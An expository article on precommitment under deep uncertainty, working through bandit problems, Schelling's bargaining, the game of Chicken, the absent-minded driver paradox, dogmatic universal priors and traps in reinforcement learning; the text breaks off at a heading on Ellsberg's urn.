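# Precommitment under deep uncertainty: committing to a strategy before knowing the environment and the other agents in it

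## What it means to commit before knowing the environment

Precommitment is an act that binds an agent's later choices, so that the agent cannot or will not revise them. A negotiator who signs away the authority to raise an offer precommits, and so does a driver who disables the brakes. Precommitment is a topic in both decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty, and game theory, the study of agents whose results depend on one another's choices. In most textbook cases, the agent knows what game it is playing. The problem is harder when the agent must commit to a long-term strategy before it has seen its environment or met the other agents in it.

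An interstellar probe is a fair example, since signals take years to travel each way. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, sort such probes by task. An "Explorer" carries out a science mission that its builders defined beforehand, in a star system whose properties they already know from remote observation. A "Philosopher" works out its exploration strategy on arrival, from what it finds there. An "Ambassador" carries equipment for first contact with an extraterrestrial intelligence. Hein and Baxter also allow for sending new software to the probe, so what is installed at launch is not final. If the builders instead fixed the software permanently at launch, they would have to choose it without having seen the planets up close, and without knowing whether anyone lives there or how the inhabitants would treat a visitor that cannot change its behavior.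 They would also have to decide how much to find out before committing.

### Policies, plans and priors

A probe whose software is fixed at launch can still respond to what it finds. Hein and Baxter describe an agent as a function π that takes the record of its actions, observations and rewards so far and returns the next action. Such a function is a *policy*, a rule that fixes an action for every history of observations the agent might have. Part of a policy might be "If the air contains oxygen, stay in orbit; otherwise land." An *open-loop plan* is a fixed sequence of actions that ignores whatever the agent observes, such as firing the engine on day 900, releasing the lander on day 950 and starting to drill on day 951. Despite its freedom on arrival, the Philosopher probe still follows a policy that its builders settled before launch, because they wrote the rule by which it learns. Even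 a program that rewrites itself at the destination follows a rewriting rule it had at launch.

Even in a small problem, there are many more policies than open-loop plans. Suppose an agent has two possible actions at each of three steps and makes one of two possible observations between steps. It has 2³ = 8 open-loop plans. A policy must specify one action for the start, one for each of the two possible first observations, and one for each of the four possible pairs of observations. That makes seven choices, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. These include the eight open-loop plans, which are the policies that give the same actions whatever the agent observes. The best policy is therefore at least as good, by the agent's own estimate, as the best open-loop plan. With ten steps there are 1,024 open-loop plans, and the number of policies has 308 digits, which is far too many to compare one by one.

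"Best" needs a standard, and before any observation the standard has to come from a *prior*, the probabilities an agent assigns before the observations in question. Write w(μ) for the prior probability of an environment μ, and V(π, μ) for the total reward the agent expects from policy π if μ is the true environment. The value of the policy *ex ante*, that is, from the agent's standpoint before it observes anything further, is

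$$V(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w(\mu)\, V(\pi, \mu).$$

Suppose the probe can land on a northern or a southern plain. Exactly one of them is solid rock, and the builders think there is a 0.6 probability that it is the northern one. A safe landing on the rock is worth 1, and a failed landing on the other plain is worth 0. The open-loop plan "land in the north" has an ex ante value of 0.6. If a perfectly reliable scan from orbit lowers the payoff by 0.1, the policy "scan, then land on the rock" has a value of 0.9. Both values depend on the assumptions behind them. For the Explorer, Hein and Baxter assume that the reward falls towards zero as the target system becomes less like the solar system the Explorer's builders trained it for.

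The formula does not guarantee a sensible w. The usual foundation for this way of choosing is the set of axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. As Binmore (2017) stresses in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, these axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent with one another. Someone who satisfies them behaves as though she had a probability for every relevant state of the world and maximised expected utility, but her probabilities need not be accurate. The builders' prior can therefore be coherent and still be badly wrong about the planet.

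### Binding oneself

An agent can pick the best policy according to its prior and later abandon it. Precommitment prevents this, and can be useful even when there is no rival to influence. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case devised by the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve at ever shorter intervals, so that all the offers are made within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), for a total of 1 if she takes them all. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10.

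Taking the first piece doesn't affect which other pieces Eve takes, so it can't change whether she ends up taking infinitely many. She is better off by 1/2 either way, so she takes it. The same argument applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends at 1 − 10 = −9. If Eve can bind herself before the first offer, she can commit to, say, ten pieces and end with about 0.999. Each additional piece would be slightly better, so there is no best number and she has to settle for one that is good enough. Arntzenius and his co-authors blame the loss on Eve's inability to bind herself, not on standard decision theory. Meacham rejects that defence of the theory, but the dispute doesn't change the fact that an agent who can bind herself does far better in this case.

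Eve's situation also helps to distinguish precommitment from intention and prediction. If she intends to stop at ten pieces, she can still drop that intention, and when the eleventh piece arrives, the argument for taking it is as good as it was for the first. If she correctly predicts that she will eat every piece, she has formed a belief about her own conduct, which doesn't change her options.

A *threat* involves somebody else. A country that announces it will fight if attacked may only be reporting what it would want to do anyway. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling focused on threats to do something the threatener would not want to do when the time came, such as bumping a car that refuses to give way. Bumping the car hurts both parties, so the other driver has reason to doubt the threat. The threatener therefore has a motive to bind himself beforehand to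 carrying it out, because he never has to do so if the threat works. Announcing the harm is the threat, and the binding makes it believable. A commitment need not contain a threat, as a fixed price or Eve's ten pieces show.

### Why anyone would give up options

In Schelling's main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, the seller knows this, and the buyer would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" achieves little, because both know that he would. So he makes an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so his claim that he won't go higher is now true. A seller who still prefers $16,000 to no sale, and who does not refuse out of spite, will give in.

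In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalled that he had thought of the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory, without having read the book. He then saw the idea in constant use during five years of work on foreign-aid and military negotiations.

The device can fail if the seller finds the third party and pays a modest sum for the buyer's release, because the range of possible prices is then as open as before. It also fails if the buyer cannot make the bet evident to the seller, and he has then given up his flexibility for nothing. Schelling's 1956 article also covers bargainers who must commit by letter. A signed offer binds its author at once but reaches the other side only later, so both may sign before either letter arrives. If their demands are incompatible, there is no sale, even though some price would have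 suited both. Weaker commitments can have milder results. Dutta (2024), in the *Review of Economic Studies*, models bargainers who can back down at a cost, and finds either immediate agreement or a period of incompatible demands that ends in costly concessions.

### The game of Chicken

The game of Chicken is a simpler example of the same logic. Two drivers, Ann and Bob, head towards each other. Each can dare (drive on) or yield (swerve). In each cell below, Ann's payoff comes first.

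| | Bob yields | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann yields** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **Ann dares** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Ann expects Bob to yield, she prefers to dare, which gives her 0 rather than −0.5. If she expects him to dare, she prefers to yield, which gives her −1 rather than −10. Let p be the probability she assigns to Bob's daring. Her expected payoff is −10p if she dares and −p − 0.5(1 − p) = −0.5 − 0.5p if she yields. The two are equal at p = 1/19, so Ann should dare only if she puts the chance of Bob's daring below about 5 per cent.

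Without commitment, the game has three equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which neither driver can gain by changing strategy alone. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields, but the payoffs don't determine which driver dares. In the third, each driver dares with probability 1/19 and has an expected payoff of about −0.53, and the two crash in one meeting out of 361 on average.

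Now suppose Ann throws her steering wheel out of the window while Bob is watching, an example from *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019). Bob can now get only −10 by crashing or −1 by yielding, so he yields. Ann gets 0, the best payoff in the table, after giving up the option to yield, which she might well have needed. In Schelling's version, the driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, which leaves the other driver with what lawyers call the last clear chance to avoid the accident. The two payoffs add up to −1 in every cell except the crash, so compared with both drivers yielding, Ann gains half a point and Bob loses half a point.

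The result depends on Bob seeing the commitment, Ann being unable to undo it, and Bob being able and willing to respond. If Bob is looking at the radio when Ann throws out her steering wheel, he dares or yields as he would have anyway, and Ann can no longer swerve. If he suspects she has a spare wheel, he may drive on, since she would rather yield and take −1 than crash and take −10. If Bob has already thrown out his own wheel, both get −10. That last danger gives each of them a reason to commit first, a problem Kokotajlo calls a commitment race.

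Schelling noticed that a party can benefit from being unable to receive messages. If the other side knows that the party cannot receive them, it cannot deter that party by announcing a commitment. An interstellar probe without a receiver would be in that position, but it also couldn't learn that the inhabitants of its destination had committed themselves first.

### Four kinds of ignorance

Ann knows her payoffs, Bob's payoffs and everything either of them can do. The builders of the probe know much less, and "uncertainty" is too broad a word for what they don't know.

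*Risk* is uncertainty with probabilities that the agent has good grounds to trust. A roulette wheel is the standard example, and a valve that stuck once in a thousand tests is close enough to count. The ex ante formula works as intended in these cases.

*Ambiguity* is uncertainty that an agent represents by a set of probability distributions, because it has no good reason to settle on one. Suppose the builders know only that the chance of life on the planet is between 10 and 50 per cent. Landing is worth 10 if the planet is dead and −10 if it is living, because the probe would contaminate it. Staying in orbit is worth 4 either way. The expected value of landing is 8 if the chance of life is 10 per cent and 0 if it is 50 per cent, so landing is better than orbiting at one end of the range and worse at the other. The builders therefore can't choose by expected value until they add a rule for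 handling the whole set of distributions.

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from what an agent already knows, when it lacks the time or computing power to work it out. In chess, both players see the board and know the rules, but neither knows whether White can force a win. Agents that know each other's programs may likewise be unable to work out what those programs will output. Kokotajlo points out that real agents cannot be logically omniscient, so they have to decide how long to think before they commit.

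*Unawareness* is failing to conceive of a possibility at all, rather than considering it improbable. Binmore's example is Isaac Newton, whom nobody would blame for not considering that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add up. An environment that nobody conceived of has no term in the sum in the ex ante formula. This is a particular problem for a committed agent, because a policy defined on sensor readings will still produce an action in such an environment, but nobody will have chosen that action with the environment in mind.

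Savage contrasted the proverb "look before you leap" with "cross that bridge when you come to it", and his theory formalises the first. Binmore, in *Making decisions in large worlds*, uses the proverbs to define small and large worlds. A world is small if it is always feasible to look before you leap, and large if there are bridges you cannot cross until you reach them. Choosing a complete policy in advance means looking before every leap. Savage did not think people could do that even for a picnic or a game of chess, as he says in a passage his son quotes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). The only obstacle in chess seems to be the amount of calculation, whereas a picnic can be affected by events that no one thought to list.

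### What "deep uncertainty" covers

The phrase "deep uncertainty" comes from policy analysis. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, defines uncertainty as deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that relate the main driving forces to one another, the probability distributions for the key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still uses nearly the same wording.

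This covers ambiguity, since a set of distributions represents not knowing which model or distribution is right. It leaves out plain risk. Disagreement about values is not one of the four kinds of ignorance, and it doesn't arise for a single agent that knows what it wants. Logical uncertainty is missing too, and Lempert and his co-authors more or less assume it away when they say that computers can work out the implications of any set of assumptions without error, however long the chain of reasoning.

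The 2003 study deals only partly with unawareness. According to the study, forces that are hard to imagine today may dominate the long-term future, so its team asked a group of RAND experts to invent surprises and then stress-tested the candidate strategies against them. This is a sensible exercise, but it can include only surprises that someone has thought of, and it leaves out the possibilities that occurred to no one involved.

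The remedy in this literature is to look for strategies that do reasonably well across a very large number of scenarios, instead of the best strategy for one forecast. Such strategies usually adapt. In the study's example, on sustainable development, the most promising strategy set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted measures every year to reach them, subject to limits on cost. This is a policy in the sense defined above, and very different from an open-loop plan. It is hardly a precommitment, though, because later governments can drop it.

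### Planets and other drivers

The builders are uncertain about both the environment and the other agents in it, and the ex ante formula shows how these two problems differ. Rock, weather and radiation can respond to what the probe does, as when ice cracks under its drill. But the physical environment does not respond to the probe's policy, which includes what it would have done if its sensors had read differently. The choice of policy therefore makes no planet more or less likely, so the builders can use one prior over planets to compare all policies, even if their ignorance is severe and the prior leaves some planets out.

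Unlike a fixed fact about the road, the chance that Bob dares depends on whether he has seen Ann throw her steering wheel out of the window, or has worked out that she will. If Ann estimates how often Bob dares against ordinary drivers and uses that number to evaluate a visible commitment, she will get the wrong answer. She needs a prior over the rules for responding to her that Bob may have settled on before they met, such as "yield to anyone who has visibly lost the wheel" or "dare regardless". Bob needs a similar prior about Ann. Any inhabitants of the probe's destination would need one about the probe, and they might act on it before the probe lands.

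## Committing to a plan that includes exploration

If the builders of the probe are unsure only about the planet, they don't need to look at it before committing to a policy. A policy such as "scan, then land on the rock" already includes the looking, and under fairly ordinary conditions they lose nothing by committing to it at launch.

### Ten rounds with two arms

A small gambling problem makes the comparison exact. In each of ten rounds, an agent pulls one of two arms. Arm A always pays 0.5. Arm B pays either 1 or nothing. It pays 1 with probability 0.9 if it is a good arm and 0.1 if it is a bad one. The agent thinks B is equally likely to be good or bad, and B's type doesn't change between rounds. Statisticians call this a *bandit* problem, after "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine.

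Before the first pull, B's chance of paying is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so B is worth as much per round as A. An open-loop plan fixes all ten pulls in advance, so every such plan is worth 5.0.

Now suppose the policy is to try B once, then keep it after a success or switch to A after a failure. A success raises the probability that B is good from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises B's expected payment per round to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A failure lowers B's expected payment to 0.18, below A's 0.5. The first round is worth 0.5. Each later round is equally likely to be worth 0.82 or 0.5, an average of 0.66, so the policy is worth 0.5 + 9 × 0.66 = 6.44.

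An agent that does not commit at the start, pulls B once, and only then picks an arm for the other nine rounds also gets 6.44. It gains nothing by delaying the choice, because the policy already specifies which arm to pull after either result of the trial.

A slightly better policy, and the best one possible, is to keep pulling B until its failures outnumber its successes, then play A for the rest of the game. This policy averages about 6.56. An agent that knew from the start whether B was good would average 7.0. Not knowing lowers the average by 0.44, whether the agent commits early or late.

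### Why planning and updating agree

The general result is an old one in decision theory. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call a strategy *time consistent* if the agent, at every point of choice it actually reaches, finds no other way of continuing that has a higher expected payoff. In a finite problem, a policy is ex ante optimal if and only if it is time consistent, provided that four conditions hold:

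- The agent has a single prior and updates it by conditioning, which means that it drops the possibilities its observations rule out and rescales the rest.
- It has perfect recall, so it remembers everything it has observed and done.
- Its preferences stay the same.
- The environment does not react to the policy itself.

To see why, let h be some record of actions and observations. Write P(h) for the prior probability that policy π leads to h, and V(π | h) for the total reward the agent expects once it has that record. The ex ante value then splits into two parts:

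$$V(\pi) = P(h)\,V(\pi \mid h) + (\text{contribution of all courses of events without } h).$$

Suppose the agent reaches h and finds a continuation that is better than π's by an amount d. It could have included that continuation in its policy from the start, for use only after h. This would have raised the policy's expected value by P(h) × d without changing anything in the cases where h isn't reached, so π was not the best policy. The converse also holds. At the agent's first choice, the whole problem is still ahead, so a policy that can't be improved on at that point is also the best one ex ante.

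In the bandit, let h be a failure in the first round, which has probability 0.5. After h, staying with B for the remaining nine rounds yields 9 × 0.32 = 2.88 less in expectation than switching to A. A planner who commits in advance to staying with B after h therefore loses 0.5 × 2.88 = 1.44, which brings the expected total back to 5.0.

The proof uses each condition. Conditioning preserves the relative probabilities of the surviving environments, so the agent at h adds up the same terms as the planner did. Perfect recall lets the agent change what it does after h without changing what it does anywhere else. Stable preferences mean that the planner and the later agent measure d on the same scale. The last condition keeps the second part of the sum fixed. Without it, a predictor could change that part by rewarding the agent for what it would have done after h.

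The prior may still be bad. For example, an agent certain that B is bad would never try it. The result also doesn't cover Meacham's Eve, who faces infinitely many offers of apple and has no best policy.

An updateful agent matches the best policy only if it takes into account what it will learn from each pull. Suppose A paid 0.51. An agent that considered only the next round would choose A every time and end with 5.1, while trying B once would be worth about 6.5. The standard method is backward induction, in which the agent works out the best last pull for every possible record, then the best pull before that, and so on to the first. Perfect recall makes it fairly simple to check that a strategy is optimal, since it is enough that the agent cannot improve it by changing a single decision at a time.

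Under these conditions, binding neither helps nor harms an agent that is alone with its environment. It would have kept to the policy anyway.

### Information that costs nothing

The first pull of B is a free experiment, since B is worth the same as A in that round. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem about such experiments, in answer to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should use the probability based on the jockey's name and many other facts, rather than the one based on the jockey's name alone, if both are correct relative to their evidence, as the logical theory of probability holds. Good answered that using free evidence never lowers expected utility, and raises it unless one act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out his argument step by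 step.

The proof rests on a fact about sums. Let g(k, j) be what result k contributes to the expected utility of act j, that is, the probability of the result times the expected utility of the act given the result. An agent that chooses before the experiment must take one act for all results. An agent that chooses afterwards can take the best act for each. Since the best entry in each column is at least as large as the entry in any fixed row,

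$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j).$$

For the nine rounds after the first pull of B, the entries are these:

| | B succeeded | B failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A nine times** | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| **Play B nine times** | 3.69 | 0.81 | 4.50 |
| **Play the better arm** | 3.69 | 2.25 | 5.94 |

The experiment is worth 5.94 − 4.50 = 1.44, which is the whole advantage of the simple policy over an open-loop plan.

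Frank Ramsey proved a version of Good's result before Good did, in a note from the 1920s that was published much later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell adds another predecessor, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* points out that the proof assumes, among other things, that the experiment leaves the world as it was. In his counterexample, from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment but uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry. Testing the strength of ice by drilling through it has a similar problem. The agent must also expect to update properly and then choose the best act by its new beliefs. An agent who thinks a villain is about to put a worm in its brain that will make it believe the opposite of what it observes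 has good reason to decline the experiment. The theorem also fails for some decision theories when the agent faces a predictor.

Other assumptions can be dropped. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the theorem to observations that make something more probable without making it certain. Skyrms removed every restriction on what the agent might observe. The agent only has to trust the coming change of belief, meaning that its present probability for each proposition equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. This helps when a probe's builders cannot list its possible sensor readings, though they still need a prior over the states of the planet that matter.

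### Waiting before an irreversible step

Gathering information usually means giving something up, often time. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, both published in 1974, showed that waiting has a value of its own when an action is irreversible. Economists call this *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

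Suppose that building on a valley is worth 20 if the work starts now and 18 if it starts next year. Left wild, the valley is worth either 30 or nothing, with equal probability, and by next year everyone will know which. Building now (20) beats a promise never to build (15), so someone who sees only those two choices will build. But waiting a year is worth 24 on average, because half the time the valley proves to be worth 30 and stays wild, and half the time the builders start late and get 18. Without the news, waiting would be worth only 18, so the news is worth 6 and the delay loses 2. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the corresponding rule for investment, which is to invest only when deferring would lose more than the expected value of the information that comes from waiting.

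This is a reason only against committing to an irreversible *action*, though it is often taken as a reason not to commit at all. The owners could commit today to the policy "wait a year, then build unless the valley is worth 30", and that policy is also worth 24.

Waiting helps only if the information arrives by itself. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher had in mind a case where people learn about the consequences of development over time, whether or not they develop. In the bandit, by contrast, an agent can play A for years without learning anything about B. If the owners could find out what the valley was worth only by building on a corner of it, the same reasoning might favour building on that corner now.

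### The absent-minded driver

The agreement between planning and updating depends on perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example is a man in a bar who is planning his drive home at night on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (4), and if he passes both he spends the night at a motel (1). The exits look identical, and when he comes to one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

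He can't plan to take only the second exit. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by tossing a coin at each exit, which gives him 1.25 on average. (With perfect recall, randomising would never beat the best fixed policy.) Let p be his chance of continuing at an exit. He reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so from the bar his plan is worth

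$$V(p) = p^2 + 4p(1-p) = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The best chance of continuing is p = 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

Now he is on the road and sees an exit. Under his plan he comes to the first exit on every trip and to the second on two trips out of three, so three fifths of his arrivals are at the first. If he believes with probability 0.6 that this is the first exit, and resets his chance of continuing to p for this exit and any later one, he expects

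$$0.6\,(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p - 1.8p^2.$$

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3. So he wants to change his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. The change would also make him worse off, because a driver who continued with probability 1/3 on every trip would average only 1.

The earlier proof fails because the driver can come to the same "record" twice on one trip. A trip that passes both exits counts once in his calculation at the bar but twice in his calculation on the road, once for each arrival. By the calculation on the road, the only plan he would never want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 when calculated at the bar.

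Ordinary forgetting can cause a similar problem. A person may read a report too detailed to memorise, yet remember the conclusion he drew from it. He does better deciding with the report in front of him than before reading it or after forgetting it. With perfect recall, the timing of the decision wouldn't matter.

### What the driver decides at an exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver reasons differently at the bar and on the road, but deny that this is inconsistent. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what he does there, and should take his behavior at the other exit as given. If he would continue at the other exit with probability 2/3, then exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, they say that, in general,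 the decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage.

Gilboa reaches the same figure in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* by treating the driver as two agents, one of whom is chosen at random to act first.

Piccione and Rubinstein replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that these assumptions are possible but not necessary. If the driver will face exactly the same situation at the next exit, he may reasonably treat a change of mind now as evidence about what he will do then. They also object that Gilboa's two agents have an option the driver lacks. One agent could always exit and the other always continue, for an expected payoff of 2.

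Their first paper describes another difficulty with the one-exit-at-a-time test. The best plan always passes, but in other decision problems a worse plan can pass too. Suppose someone makes two choices that need to match, and forgets the first before making the second. If he is following the worse of two matching pairs, he can't improve it by changing either choice alone, so he has to settle on the better pair beforehand.

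Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, propose a third answer by rejecting the premise that the driver learns nothing on the road. When he sees an exit, he learns that he has not already turned off at the first one. They find that after updating on this, he should continue with probability √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, though the best plan at the bar is still to continue with probability 2/3. They don't consider this inconsistent, because his information has changed.

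Milano and Perea support the proposal with an argument about bets. Suppose the driver follows the 2/3 plan, which gives him a 2/3 chance of avoiding the disastrous area, and he still assigns that outcome a probability of 2/3 when he sees an exit. At the bar, a bookmaker offers him a bet that wins 3 if he avoids the area and loses 5 if he doesn't. At every exit, the bookmaker offers another bet that loses 2 if he avoids the area and wins 4.5 if he doesn't. Each bet looks favourable when he takes it. But if he avoids the area, he has taken the second bet twice and is down 1, and if he doesn't, he is down 0.5. Milano and Perea prove that he is safe from such guaranteed losses only if he updates as they recommend, which here means raising his probability from 2/3 to 0.8 when he sees an exit.

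The bets don't settle what he should do, however. Counting arrivals at exits, as Piccione and Rubinstein do, also gives 0.8, and with those beliefs Aumann and colleagues' driver still keeps to 2/3. The remaining disagreement is about how much the driver settles when he chooses at an exit:

| What his choice at an exit settles | Chance of continuing | Value from the bar |
|---|---|---|
| That exit only | 2/3 | 1.33 |
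| That exit and any later one | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Every exit on the trip, including one already passed | 0.53 | 1.28 |

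## What a poor prior does to an early commitment

An agent that updates a single prior and remembers everything will not want to abandon the policy it initially judged best. That policy may still be bad, because the agent used its prior to choose it.

### When arm B is not worth a try

Suppose that in the ten-round bandit the agent gives arm B a probability p of being good, instead of 0.5. Trying B once and keeping it only after a success earns 8.64 on average if B is good and 4.24 if it is bad, so the plan is worth

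$$8.64p + 4.24(1-p) = 4.24 + 4.4p.$$

Always playing A is worth 5, so the trial is worthwhile only if p is above 0.76/4.4, or about 0.17. If the agent instead drops B as soon as its failures equal its successes, the threshold falls to about 0.12, the lowest for any plan with this number of rounds. With a thousand rounds, it falls to about 0.0014.

An agent with p = 0.1 and ten rounds to play therefore chooses A every time, and ends with the same p it started with. If B is good, the agent earns 5 when it could have earned 9. Putting off the commitment wouldn't have helped, because here too, planning in advance and updating along the way lead to the same choices.

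Too much optimism does less harm, because the agent pulls B and so gets the evidence that corrects its mistake. An agent that is 99 per cent sure B is good when it is bad will drop B once the failures outnumber the successes by three, losing about 1.5 on average.

### Dogmatic priors

A prior can give every possibility some weight and still serve an agent poorly. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly, maximises expected reward under a *universal prior*, which gives a positive probability to every computable environment. The weights depend on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, because environments with shorter programs on that machine get more weight. For pure prediction the choice matters little, since it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal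 Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there is no similar limit on its effect for an agent that acts.

Leike and Hutter's main construction starts with any computable policy π, such as "always play A", and an ordinary universal mixture ξ of environments. They define another environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new prior weights ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε. It is still universal because ξ already contains every computable environment.

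If ε = 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that departing from π leads to hell, so a departure is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01. It will follow π whenever it expects π to earn an average of more than 0.01. Following π never weakens its belief in hell, because ν and ξ predict different observations only after a departure.

A longer future helps the ordinary pessimist in the bandit, but not an agent who believes, say with probability 0.45, that pulling B would permanently stop all payments. Even if B is otherwise certain to be the good arm, it is worth at most 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495 per round to this agent. That is less than A's 0.5, however many rounds there are.

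In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent has to predict a sequence of bits and is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right. It scores 1/3, while guessing at random would score 1/2. Its predictions of what its own policy earns converge to the truth, so it stays wrong only about the actions it never takes.

Leike and Hutter designed this prior to fail, and they call the machine behind it unnatural. Their result shows that including the true environment in the prior is not enough to prevent this failure, but it doesn't imply that a sensible prior would behave this way. Nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. One could require a natural machine to have a short translation to and from some reference machine, but which machines count as natural would then depend on the choice of reference machine.

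### What is left of optimality without a prior

If a policy can be this bad and still be optimal by its own prior, a standard that doesn't depend on a prior would be useful. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This standard doesn't depend on a prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, including AIXI, meets it when the class contains all computable environments. Wherever a second policy departs from the first, some environment gives a reward of 1 forever for the first policy's action at that point and 0 forever for any other action. The second policy therefore can't match the first in every environment, even if the first always plays A.

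Another candidate is the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, which averages a policy's rewards over all computable environments, again weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the measure uses AIXI's own prior, but an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different one. Under some priors, doing nothing scores very close to the maximum.

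The remaining option is to force the agent to explore more than its prior recommends. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and its average performance from then on approaches the best possible, whichever universal machine defines its prior. But Leike and Hutter point out that it must take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to hurt its performance or be dangerous. They also note that an agent can meet this standard by entering a place it can never leave, because it then only has to do as well as is possible there, which may be very poorly.

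### Traps

Such a place is a *trap*, a situation that the agent can enter by exploring and cannot leave. Traps limit what anyone can guarantee about a learning agent, whatever its policy. The usual guarantee concerns *regret*, which *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines as the difference between the agent's expected utility in an environment and that of the best policy for the same environment. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round goes to zero, and the agent can reasonably be said to have learned the environment.

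Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per round in a room with one closed door. Behind the door is either a paradise that pays 1 per round or a hell that pays 0, and there is no way back. Let the agent play N rounds and open the door after τ of them, with τ = N if it never does. In the paradise case it loses 0.5 in each round it waits, so its regret is τ/2. In the hell case its regret is (N − τ)/2. Nothing the agent sees before opening the door depends on what is behind it, so τ is the same in both cases. The two regrets add up to N/2, so at least one of them is N/4 or more. This holds for every policy, whether the agent fixes it in advance or decides as it goes.

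Proofs of low regret therefore need an assumption that rules out irreversible mistakes or leaves them out of the regret. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) lists the usual ones. Some researchers reset the agent periodically, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. Others compare the agent only with what was still achievable after its earlier errors, so an agent in hell counts as a success. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) assumes *recoverability*: an agent that switches to the optimal policy at any time can still obtain most of the value, and mistakes become easier to repair as time goes on. Leike and Hutter make a similar exception to their negative results. A Bayesian agent that looks ever further ahead approaches the best possible performance if it knows that it can always get back to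 the states it has left.

These assumptions are reasonable for a game that restarts after each loss, but they are not guaranteed to hold for a probe that is about to land. Its builders can still calculate that opening the door is right if paradise is more likely than hell, but then the decision rests entirely on their prior. To rely on more than the prior, they need information from someone who already has it. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the agent has an action that hands the choice to someone else, which lets it learn about dangerous actions without trying them.

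### Doing without a single prior

An agent that distrusts its prior can treat its uncertainty as ambiguity and use a set of priors instead of one. The most common rule for such an agent is to find each policy's lowest expected value over the set and choose the policy for which this value is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized this rule in 1989.

In the bandit, this rule can make matters worse. If the agent thinks only that p is between 0.1 and 0.9, the worst case for trying B is p = 0.1, so the agent never tries B. The upper end of the range doesn't affect the decision. If the range were 0.2 to 0.9, the agent would try B.

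A different rule minimises the largest possible regret. The table compares the two rules for an agent that knows nothing about p. An agent that knew B's type would earn 9 if B is good and 5 if it is bad.

| | B good | B bad | Worst value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always play A** | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| **Always play B** | 9.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| **Try B once** | 8.64 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 0.76 |

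The worst-case rule picks A, but the regret rule picks the trial because it counts a missed opportunity as a loss. The regret rule therefore supports exploration without needing a prior. One drawback is that its ranking of two options can change when a third becomes available.

### Ellsberg's urn

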